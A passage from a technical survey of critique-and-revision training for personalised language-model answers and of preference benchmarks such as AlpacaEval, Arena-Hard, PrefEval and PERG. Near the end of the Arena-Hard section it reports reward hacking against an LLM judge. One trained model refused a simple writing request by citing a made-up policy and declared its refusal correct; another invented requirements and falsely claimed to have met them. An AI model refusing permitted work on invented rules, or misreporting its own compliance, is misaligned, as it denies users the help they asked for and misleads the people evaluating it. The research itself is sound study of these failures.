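| Critique-writing reward model, no revisions | 59.50 | 409 |
| Critique-writing reward model, with revisions | 64.07 | 447 |

More than 60% of the gain came from changing the reward model. The new reward model writes critiques, but its instructions also tell it to deduct points for using the user's full name, for irrelevant personal details and for comments meant to raise the score. They recommend 300 to 400 tokens and include a penalty for longer answers to simple questions. Zhu and colleagues did not test a scalar reward model with the same penalties, so it isn't clear whether the critiques or the penalties made the new one harder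 to exploit. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) also combines a critique-writing reward model with a penalty for padding, although its criteria vary with the user. A fixed length limit suits many people, but a particular user may prefer a different length.

Training on the best revisions worked less well than training on random ones. At the same proportion of revisions, the win rate was 64.07% with random selection, 56.98% with the highest-scoring revisions and 53.70% with those that improved most on the originals. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the value of negative examples. PPO can learn from a bad revision by making it less likely, whereas the loss in PRS only trains the model to imitate the answers it is given.

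One limit of the method is that the critic can reward details it cannot check. In the restaurant example, the critique asked for specific, practical recommendations, and the revision mentioned a restaurant on the 37th floor, a five-minute walk and a bar that serves tea until 23:00. The critic had only the question, profile and answer to judge from.

### Labels, correctors and dedicated critics

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) describes ALT, a method with no revision step. ALT labels each sampled answer with a phrase such as "very toxic" or "nontoxic" and trains the model to generate the answer y given the question x and the label f, written π(y | x, f), with the label placed before the question. At test time, the prompt contains the best label. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns from them what the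 bad labels mean.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues used ALT to reduce the average worst toxicity score in 25 attempts to 0.082, on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar method that used special tokens instead of words scored 0.148, so the meaning of the words seems to have helped. On summaries, ALT tied with a PPO-trained model after using about a sixth as many training prompts. But when GPT-3.5 wrote free-form critiques in place of fixed labels, the trained model was no better than the original. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory critiques of the same summary, which may be why the training failed. A model trained this way learns to associate even bad critiques with the answers, whereas a model revising an answer can ignore them.

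*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second, usually smaller one to correct its answers. The corrector learns μ(y | x, y₀) from about 50,000 examples, each with a question x, an answer y₀ and a correction y by GPT-4, a Llama model or a person. Its training starts with copying answers unchanged, so that it learns to keep the good parts. The corrector writes no critique and can work with a model whose weights are unavailable, but each answer requires running both models.

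With GPT-4, the small corrector improved harmlessness more than GPT-4's own critique and revision did (26.9% versus 15.3%), but improved helpfulness less (17.5% versus 26.6%). Ji and colleagues also used the corrected answers as training data, labeling each corrected answer as preferred and the original as rejected. Over three rounds, a small Llama-based model became both safer and more helpful. The corrector's principles were the same for everyone, so neither use of it adapts to a particular user.

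In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one model to criticise answers and another to edit them, using feedback and edits from more than 7,000 people. At first the editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, but reinforcement learning fixed this. Together, the two models raised a Nemotron model's Arena-Hard score from 85.0 to 87.0. The score fell slightly, to 84.6, when Nemotron criticised and edited its own answers, and to 84.5 with an editor trained without critiques. These scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, the editor trained without critiques did best, which fits the idea that critiques matter most when faults are hard to see.

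They then trained models on the output of a larger version of this system, with eight drafts per question and many critiques of each. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena-Hard, but the drafts came from Nemotron, so much of its gain probably came from imitating a stronger model. Nemotron itself rose from 85.0 to 88.4 with training, and running the full system on the test questions scored 91.0. Training therefore kept a little over half of the full system's gain while needing only one call per question.

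### Successors in 2026

Training a model to revise its answers does not necessarily improve its first answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on drafts and revisions together, with critiques from a much larger Qwen model. On most tests, its first answers were about as good as those of a model trained without critiques. The model had learned to use critiques, but it would not have one when answering a user.

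Their method therefore applies each revision directly to the prompt without the critique. The size of the update depends on:

A = R(y₁) − average R(y₀)

Each revision's score is compared with the average score of the drafts. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and that 20% of drafts succeed while every revision does. Comparing a revision with the other revisions gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing, even though 80% of its first drafts still fail. Comparing it with the drafts gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the model is trained towards the revision.

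Song and colleagues also found that training went better without importance weights, even clipped ones like those in Critique-Post-Edit. The weight for a whole answer is the product of the weights for its tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the answer's weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and small differences between answers change it greatly. Dropping the weights introduces some bias but makes training more stable.

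On LitBench, a story-writing test scored from 1 to 10, the model averaged 4.20 before training, 6.83 after reinforcement learning without critiques and 8.80 with the new method. On WritingBench, which includes kinds of writing absent from training, the scores were 5.71, 5.92 and 6.71. Training only on successful revisions, as PRS does, worked less well than the new method on the reasoning tasks where the two were compared.

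The critique can also come from the user. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains π(y | x) to move towards π(y | x, o), where o is the user's next message, such as a complaint that the answer was too long. The model learns to answer as if it had known the complaint in advance. This could supply real preferences in place of invented ones, though only from users who say what they disliked.

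Other work trains the critic, which PRS leaves out of its loss. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) revises the same draft using several critiques, scores the revisions against a rubric for that user, and trains the critic on the critique that led to the highest-scoring revision.

### Losing the critique

When the loop runs for each question, its critique shows what the model meant to change. If a user asks for a short answer and the critique praises a 500-word draft as concise, the user can easily see the misunderstanding and correct it. Wang and colleagues suggest letting users choose among several critiques and apply only those they agree with. A model trained to give the final answer directly doesn't give users this choice. Its weights then contain the same misunderstanding, and correcting it for everyone may require more training.

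A developer can avoid some of this loss by keeping the critiques behind the training examples and searching them for recurring mistakes, although they won't explain any particular answer the trained model gives later. Another option is Song and colleagues' second method, which trains the model to predict critiques as well as to answer. That model can answer in one call or, when needed, criticise its answer and try again.

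Bell and colleagues keep the critique in every answer. They first train the model on critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1, then use reinforcement learning, in which a judge compares each revision with the model's own draft. That comparison alone would reward the model for writing bad drafts that are easy to improve, so the judge also compares the draft with one from the original model. The written critique lets a reader check how the model applied each principle, but it uses extra tokens, and the revision may not follow it, as sometimes happened in Self-Refine.

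### Training on the model's own errors

A mistake in a revision affects one user, but if the revision becomes a training example, the model may repeat the mistake in many later answers. In the timeline example, the model added references without looking anything up. A reward model that scores references highly would select such answers, and training on them would teach the model to produce convincing citations more often.

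A critic from the same model may not catch these errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), another survey, describes how each round of self-improvement depends on earlier results and amplifies them. The survey presents this as an advantage, but errors can accumulate in the same way.

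A flaw that the reward model favors can spread quickly over repeated rounds of training. If one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model always scores highest, and training exactly reproduces the best of 16 independent answers, the flaw appears in 1.6% of answers after one round, 23% after two and 98% after three. This is because three rounds of choosing the best of 16 amount to choosing the best of 16³ = 4,096 original answers. Real training is less exact, and PRS also keeps its older examples and the ShareGPT data, which slows the spread. But a check of the data after the first round could easily miss a flaw that appears in most answers by the third.

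Information from outside the model is the main protection. In PRS, the model writes its own critiques, but a separate reward model chooses the answers. Critique-Post-Edit learned its critiques from GPT-4o mini, and HelpSteer3 learned its critiques from people. Song and colleagues used critiques from a model about 30 times the size of the one they were training. The large gains in these later papers are therefore evidence that training on good critiques helps, but little evidence about whether a model can keep improving on its own critiques.

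## Measuring against general preference benchmarks

Researchers tested PRS and TPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, benchmarks with fixed sets of general questions. A judge compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a baseline model. The baseline's answer may be wrong, and the tested model can beat it.

### How the two benchmarks work

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demonstration of Alpaca, an early open chat model. In the current version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions would give a win rate of 50%.

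Arena-Hard has harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics and used GPT-4 Turbo to count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for technical accuracy. They dropped weak topics and prompts with fewer than six qualities, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics to make 500.

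The baseline in the first version is an early GPT-4. The judge writes its own answer before comparing the two models' answers, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It compares each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts these into a win rate.

### Controlling for length

When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its AlpacaEval win rate over its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

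P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ(θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψγₓ)

Here θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. The last term accounts for how difficult question x is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues then set Δ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all questions.

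For example, suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1, and the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring question difficulty, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.5 + 0.76), or 56%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.5), or 38%, so the model won most comparisons only because its answers were longer.

Correcting for answer length changes how systems compare. A Mistral-based system that kept the best of 16 answers had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. With length controlled, the rates were 30.0% and 30.2%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

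It does not remove the effect of length entirely. These are the win rates of two models when Dubois and colleagues asked them for concise, ordinary or detailed answers:

| Model and measure | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

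*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that length instructions alone moved one Llama model's controlled rate between 23% and 29%.

The choice of measure can decide whether PRS appears to work. These are Ye and Ng's AlpacaEval results for plain sampling and PRS, with a reward model choosing among 16 or 32 answers:

| Model and number of answers | Controlled, plain → PRS | Raw, plain → PRS |
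|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 16 | 23.90 → 27.19 | 19.86 → 19.87 |
| Mistral-7B, 32 | 24.85 → 27.17 | 20.61 → 20.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 16 | 55.07 → 58.40 | 44.51 → 43.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 32 | 57.61 → 59.85 | 45.10 → 46.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, 32 | 32.94 → 36.70 | 30.43 → 33.46 |

With 32 answers from Mistral-7B, PRS is 2.3 points ahead on the length-controlled win rate and 0.6 behind on the raw win rate. The length correction adds 7.1 points to the PRS score and 4.2 to the other method's, which suggests that the PRS answers were shorter and that the judge's bias toward longer answers hid an improvement. But the regression fits φ separately for each system, so length may not explain the whole difference. The raw scores are also effectively tied, since a win rate near 20% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The Llama-3-8B results are better evidence for PRS because they improved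 on both measures.

Neither rate suits a user who cares about length. The raw rate tends to reward long answers even if the user wanted a short one, while the controlled rate removes the effect of length, even though length is part of what makes an answer good for this user.

### The benchmarks in 2026

According to LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the maintainers last updated the benchmark's data on 1 May 2025. Version 2 has 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative writing tasks. The baselines are o3-mini for the first set and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the second, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, list these scores:

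| Model | Difficult questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.8 | 92.4 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 55.9 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 47.9 | 72.5 |

These models are far apart on the difficult questions, but the top three are within about seven points of one another in creative writing. All of them date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show whether the benchmark can separate the leading models of late 2026. A model that beats o3-mini almost every time has little room left to improve its score.

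AlpacaEval is more dated than Arena-Hard. Its baseline is still GPT-4 Turbo, which a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, beat in Ye and Ng's 2024 tests. The third-party tracker LLM Stats lists only four models on its *AlpacaEval 2.0* page, led by IBM's Granite 3.3 8B at 62.7%. Researchers still use both benchmarks to compare methods, as Mo and colleagues did for TSAN. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses Arena-Hard to test a training method.

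Both benchmarks are too small to measure slight improvements reliably. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, note that a question helps to separate two models only if the judge's verdicts on them against the baseline differ. This happened for 45% of questions with o3 as the baseline, because o3 beat nearly everything, and for 61% with o3-mini. If one model does better on 55% of the questions that separate them, an 80% chance of detecting its lead takes 617 such questions, which requires a benchmark of 1,012 to 1,372 questions. If it does better on 60%, a benchmark of 251 to 341 questions is enough. PRS's 1.2-point lead with Mistral Large on the original 500 questions is therefore weak evidence.

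### Questions without a stated preference

In one Arena-Hard prompt from the dataset on Hugging Face, a user asks for a list of complications that two EU laws could cause for individual software developers, without specifying whether they want five short bullet points or a full legal explanation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes the standard instructions, which tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. The judge has to decide how to balance these, so a high score means that the answers suited the judge's preferences.

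A benchmark that perfectly reproduced Chatbot Arena's ranking would still not show whether a model can satisfy someone with unusual tastes, because the ranking combines the votes of many visitors. Developers can also aim for the average vote. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

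A model can score lower on a general preference benchmark by doing what a user asks. When GPT-4 Turbo followed a request to be concise while keeping all the necessary information, its raw win rate fell by 27 percentage points and its length-controlled win rate fell by 8.

Ye and Ng's common preference, which is for informative, detailed and in-depth answers, has the opposite effect. Ye and Ng note, citing earlier work, that more detailed answers improve performance on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, so adding this preference to the test prompt steers the model towards answers that the judge scores higher. Their model trained on plain samples had a win rate of 80.40% over davinci-003 without the preference and 82.60% with it. Llama-2-Chat-13B, a model of the same size, scored 81.09%, so adding one sentence to the prompt moved their model from below Llama-2-Chat-13B to above it.

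Li, Chiang and colleagues found a larger effect on Arena-Hard. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. They then applied style control, which adds answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry fit. With that adjustment, the request for detail lowered the score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

Comparing PRS with preference-conditioned sampling is still fair because both prompts contain the common preference, though the scores of Ye and Ng's trained models are not adjusted for length. But a test can show that a method follows a user's preference only if the judge is given that preference.

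### Errors in the judge's verdicts

Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same set of answers. Each row gives one judge's win rates for four models over GPT-4 Turbo:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
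| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but it also scored the other three models higher, by 6.9 points on average. The difference of about 6 points is its apparent self-preference. The same calculation gives about 8.5 points for Claude 3 Opus. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so these biases were smaller than most of the differences between the models.

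The bias can extend to a judge's whole model family. Li, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did, and Claude models lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reduced this bias. It should matter less when researchers compare two sampling methods on the same model, because both sets of answers come from one family.

Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. AlpacaEval puts the answers in random order and Arena-Hard uses both orders, so neither model gets an advantage on average. Individual verdicts can still be unreliable. In Ueda and Takayanagi's 2025 story experiment, the small judge changed its choice when the order changed in about half of the comparisons.

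Even an unchanged setup gives different verdicts when researchers rerun it. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard questions three times, at temperature zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but between any two runs the outcome (a win, a tie or a loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of questions. Most changes were on close calls. When GPT-4.1 had rated the answers equal in a separate run, the outcome changed 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had rated one much better. The overall score stayed stable because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

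Yorke measured agreement between judgments with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeated GPT-4.1 runs agreed more with each other (average kappa 0.76) than GPT-4.1 did with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.44). Even so, switching to Gemini changed the overall score by only 0.18 points. A judge can therefore be adequate for comparing two models over hundreds of questions but a poor choice for picking one revision over another or labelling training data.

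### Agreement between judges and people

When Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine in 2023, GPT-4's choices agreed with people's between 68% and 82% of the time, depending on the task. Later figures vary just as much. In 2025, Balepur and colleagues' small judge agreed with people 62% of the time and Ueda and Takayanagi's agreed 63% of the time, while GPT-4.1 agreed with Zhu and colleagues' experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Each judge therefore needs to be checked against people's choices on the task it will be used for.

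Random errors by the judge make differences between systems look smaller. If people prefer A's answers 60% of the time and the judge matches their choices 65% of the time, A's measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 53%. Testing on more questions would help detect this smaller lead, but it would not correct errors that consistently favour one side, for example because its answers are longer.

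Researchers also compare whole rankings. In 2024, Li, Chiang and colleagues reported a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, meaning they put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 newer models with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and found an average correlation of only 0.48, or about 74% of pairs. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the baseline model, and the strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. The two studies used different models and judges, so the drop doesn't show that judges have become worse, but the high correlation from 2024 no longer describes how the benchmark performs.

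### When the critic, reward model and judge share a bias

A judge can't catch errors that it shares with the reward model, even if it took no part in selecting the answers. The reward model's score was split earlier into quality q, meaning how well the answer suits the user, and error e. Adding a shared bias s, such as a bias toward detailed answers, gives R = q + s + e. The judge's score is J = q + s + e′, where e′ is its own error.

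If q, s and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, choosing the best of 32 answers by R raises each of them by an average of 1.2 standard deviations. The judge's score then rises by 2.4, twice the improvement in q. The score is unaffected by e, but it counts s as quality, and asking more questions would not correct this. If the user wanted a short answer, a higher s would tend to come with a lower q, and the judge's score could rise even though the answers had become worse for that user.

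PRS is vulnerable to this problem. It used UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences, to select training answers, and GPT-4 also judged the trained models. When the critic is given the common preference, it too is likely to suggest adding detail. The critique, the reward and the win rate can then all indicate the same improvement without being independent evidence of it.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to score highly with a small Qwen judge, which had learned from the verdicts and reasoning of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The trained model also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3.

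The model had not learned to write well. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, citing a platform policy it had made up. It then added an end-of-response marker and a note that the refusal was correct. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, invented extra requirements and claimed to have met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, and this version scored 86.2% on the difficult questions, almost level with o3.

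These models went through far more optimisation than choosing among 32 answers, and two other base models did not reach the same scores on Arena-Hard. But the trick worked even though the benchmark used a different judge, different questions and pairwise comparisons instead of single scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the trick, but the model still failed to detect it. They had discovered the trick by reading the answers themselves.

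## Measuring whether a stated preference was followed

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow preferences from earlier in a conversation. PrefEval gives the judge the user's preference, which AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do not. The paper also compares critique and revision with simpler methods, including a one-sentence reminder.

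### PrefEval

PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 everyday topics, such as travel, shopping and pets. A generic answer to each question would probably violate the user's preference. For example, someone who dislikes jazz might ask what to do in New Orleans, where many of the usual recommendations involve jazz. A model that ignores the preference is therefore unlikely to pass by luck.

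Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 tests. In the first, the user states the preference in one sentence. In the second, the user reveals it by accepting or rejecting options that the assistant offers. In the third, the user mentions it in passing during four to eight turns about something else. Zhao and colleagues then insert unrelated turns from real chat logs, up to about 100,000 tokens, before the user asks the question. The test therefore measures whether the model remembers the preference as well as whether it follows it.

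The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, makes four separate yes-or-no checks on each answer. Together they identify four types of error:

| Error | Violates the preference | Mentions a preference | Invents the preference | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Hallucinated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unhelpful | No | Either | – | No |

An answer passes if it has none of these errors. The last error type keeps a model from passing by recommending nothing. Read literally, the rules would pass an answer that was unhelpful and also violated the preference, but such answers are probably rare. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's evaluations by hand and disagreed with 5%.

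#### Reminders and self-critique

The reminder is a request, placed after the question, for an answer "consistent with my preference", without restating the preference. In the self-critique condition, the model first answers with no reminder. It then gets a second prompt to check its answer against any preferences the user stated earlier and write a two-sentence critique, and a third to revise the answer. In the retrieval condition, a separate program finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt.

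These are the percentages of answers that passed when the user had stated the preference explicitly:

| Turns in between and model | Unprompted | Reminder | Self-critique | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, Claude 3 Sonnet | 13 | 99 | 93 | 92 |
| 10, Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 92 | 91 | 85 |
| 10, Llama 3 8B | 10 | 85 | 74 | 88 |
| 10, Llama 3 70B | 12 | 46 | 87 | 85 |
| 10, Mistral 7B | 17 | 90 | 90 | 91 |
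| 10, Mixtral 8x7B | 15 | 93 | 81 | 91 |
| 70, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 | 87 | 63 | 78 |
| 70, Claude 3 Haiku | 9 | 48 | 40 | 63 |
| 70, Mistral 7B | 10 | 46 | 21 | 73 |
| 70, Mixtral 8x7B | 12 | 80 | 41 | 71 |
| 300, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 | 55 | 22 | 70 |
| 300, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 32 | 19 | 51 |

Self-critique did far better than the unprompted answer every time. The reminder did better still in all six comparisons at 70 and 300 turns, with one model call instead of three. At 10 turns, the two methods were effectively tied for two models, while Llama 3 70B did much better with self-critique. Its 46% score with the reminder is hard to explain, since the smaller Llama model reached 85%.

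The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of critique, because the critique prompt also reminds the model of the user's preferences. The two conditions differ in when the reminder is given. With self-critique, it comes after the model has written a draft that is usually wrong, and the model then has to replace most of it. The results are good evidence for putting the preference in the first prompt, as PRS does, but they don't show whether critique and revision would improve a draft written with the reminder.

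At 10 turns, such a revision would have helped Claude 3 Sonnet very little. Only 1% of its answers with a reminder failed, so a reviser that spoiled just over 1% of the good ones would have done more harm than good. At 300 turns, 45% failed, so there was more to repair. But the critic would first have had to find the preference in a very long conversation, which the self-critique scores suggest was difficult.

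In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on answers it had given when reminded of the user's preference, but left the reminder out of the training prompts. On topics absent from training, the trained model followed preferences better without a reminder than the original model did with retrieval. As with PRS, training let the model do in one step what had needed extra prompting.

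#### The multiple-choice version

PrefEval also has a multiple-choice version, in which only one of four answers fits the preference. This version needs no judge, and its scores correlate at 0.73 with those for written answers across models, methods and conversation lengths.

Self-critique often lowered these scores for the Claude models and Mixtral. With about 84,000 tokens of conversation, it reduced accuracy from 53% to 37% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 46% to 28% for Claude 3 Haiku. Random guessing would give 25%. Zhao and colleagues read the critiques and found that models that failed to retrieve the preference tended to generate a false one and switch to another option at random.

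A rough calculation shows how often this would have to happen. If Sonnet switched at random in a share s of cases, its accuracy after revision would be:

(1 − s) × 0.53 + s × 0.47/3

This equals 0.37 when s is about 0.43. The critique prompt didn't give the model the option of saying it couldn't find a preference. That option might have prevented some of these switches.

### Newer models and longer conversations

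PrefEval's main results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. On its restaurant questions, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, already did much better than most. With a reminder, it passed 98% of the time even after 300 turns, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Without a reminder, it passed only 14% of the time, so it could find the preference but usually didn't unless prompted.

Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *From Volume to Value* (2026) uses its explicit preferences to test how a device should store a user's history. A closely related benchmark, RealPref, has results for newer models. For RealPref, Guo, Li and colleagues (*Towards Natural Personalization*, 2026) had GPT-4.1 create 100 fictional users with 13 preferences each. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on conversations of up to 247,000 tokens, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

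The models did worse as conversations grew longer and preferences became less explicit. In conversations of 142,000 tokens, a reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as worked examples or retrieval, at lower cost. Retrieval was best at 247,000 tokens. The models also had trouble extending a preference to a new subject, such as inferring that a user who likes eco-friendly cosmetics might also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The comparison did not include self-critique, so the PrefEval result still needs repeating on current models.

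Guo and colleagues also found a weakness in multiple-choice tests. If the user dislikes something and three of the four options contain it, the model can pick the odd one out without knowing the preference. Models scored closer to chance when they saw one option at a time and had to say whether it was suitable. PrefEval has the same weakness, because three of its four options conflict with the preference. This may be why Claude 3 Sonnet picked the right option about half the time in long conversations, even though only 8% of its unprompted written answers passed.

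One of the three scores in RealPref's rubric measures whether the model is aware of the preference, and the judge looks for a mention of it in the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that models can learn to add such mentions without making the advice more useful. The other two scores, for how well the content fits the preference and how helpful it is, are harder to raise by adding mentions.

The latest models still follow preferences better when the prompt states them clearly. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested models on tasks whose answers depended on preferences, objectives or constraints. On the preference tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 65.6% correctly with the original wording and 98.9% with the requirements in JSON. Claude 5 Sonnet improved less, from 94.2% to 97.2%. Developers could therefore try rewriting the preference as an explicit list of requirements before adding a critique.

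### Following the preference and getting the facts right

PrefEval doesn't check whether recommendations are accurate, so a model could pass by inventing a restaurant that suits the user. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PERG, a set of 7,208 multiple-choice questions from three existing tests of academic knowledge, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. PERG pairs each question with a preference about presentation, such as wanting a concise answer or historical context. The preference should change how the model explains its answer but not which option it picks.

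A stated preference sometimes changes both the answer and the explanation that comes with it. One model correctly answered "only once" when asked how many times a cat can die. When the user wanted context and background, it chose "A cat has nine lives" and then explained that this is a popular saying.

The researchers take the questions that a model answers correctly without a preference and ask them again with one. They then calculate three rates:

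- **Breakage:** the share of these questions that the model now gets wrong.
- **Alignment failure:** the share of answers that don't follow the preference.
- **Robustness error:** the share with either fault.

An answer key determines whether the choice is correct. GPT-4o mini rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the answer follows the preference, and a score of 3 or higher counts as following it. On 200 examples, its judgments agreed closely with the majority view of four of the researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.85).

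PERG includes a self-critique condition. Unlike in PrefEval, the first draft already takes the preference into account, and the critique has to consider both the facts and the preference. The table also shows Pref-Aligner, the researchers' own method, in which the model answers without the preference and then edits the answer to fit it. The first figure in each cell is breakage and the second is robustness error, both in percent:

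| Model | Preference in prompt | Self-critique | Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 / 20.9 | 19.6 / 24.7 | 12.5 / 18.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 / 9.0 | 6.0 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 / 33.8 | 18.7 / 26.5 | 30.9 / 33.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 / 26.1 | 18.7 / 22.2 | 14.9 / 18.9 |

Self-critique reduced the overall error for both Mistral models, barely changed it for the larger Llama model and increased it for the smaller one. Breakage rose for three of the four models, so asking a model to check its facts did not reliably prevent it. Mixtral improved entirely because it followed the preference more often.

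Pref-Aligner had the lowest robustness error for three of these models. On factual questions, a preference can interfere with the reasoning, so it makes sense to settle the answer before changing its style. The advice to put the preference in the first draft seems better suited to requests such as a holiday plan, where the preference determines what the right answer is.

The test also favours Pref-Aligner. It includes only questions that the model got right without a preference, and Pref-Aligner starts by answering without one. With temperature set to zero, its draft should nearly always be correct, so almost any wrong answer should come from the editing step. Even so, the method raised the robustness error of some models, from 20.5% to 27.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 88.9% for Janus, mostly because the edited answers didn't follow the preference.

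Some of the breakage may have little to do with what the user wants. When Okite and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B five irrelevant preferences, including one for vegan skincare, breakage was 5.5%, almost the same as with a relevant preference. Any change to the prompt may flip answers the model was unsure of. Breakage also doesn't count questions that the model gets right only when it sees a preference, so it isn't the net loss of accuracy. GPT-4.1 had a breakage rate of 5.0% and nearly always followed the preference, but the researchers did not test it with self-critique.

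### Rubrics for several preferences

A user with four preferences may not be satisfied with an answer that meets three of them very well. The Multifaceted benchmark, from the researchers who created Janus, gives the judge a separate rubric for each preference. Luo and colleagues tested MATO on a version that draws its preferences from a list of 107.

The evaluation reports the average score, the share of answers that score at least 3 on every preference, and the average of each answer's lowest score. An answer with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an average of 4 but fails one preference completely. With Llama 3.2 1B, the choice of measure changed which method looked better. Listing the preferences in the prompt gave an average score of 3.07, compared with 2.78 for Linear Alignment, a method that adjusts token probabilities. But Linear Alignment met all four preferences in 37% of answers, compared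 with 31% for listing them in the prompt.

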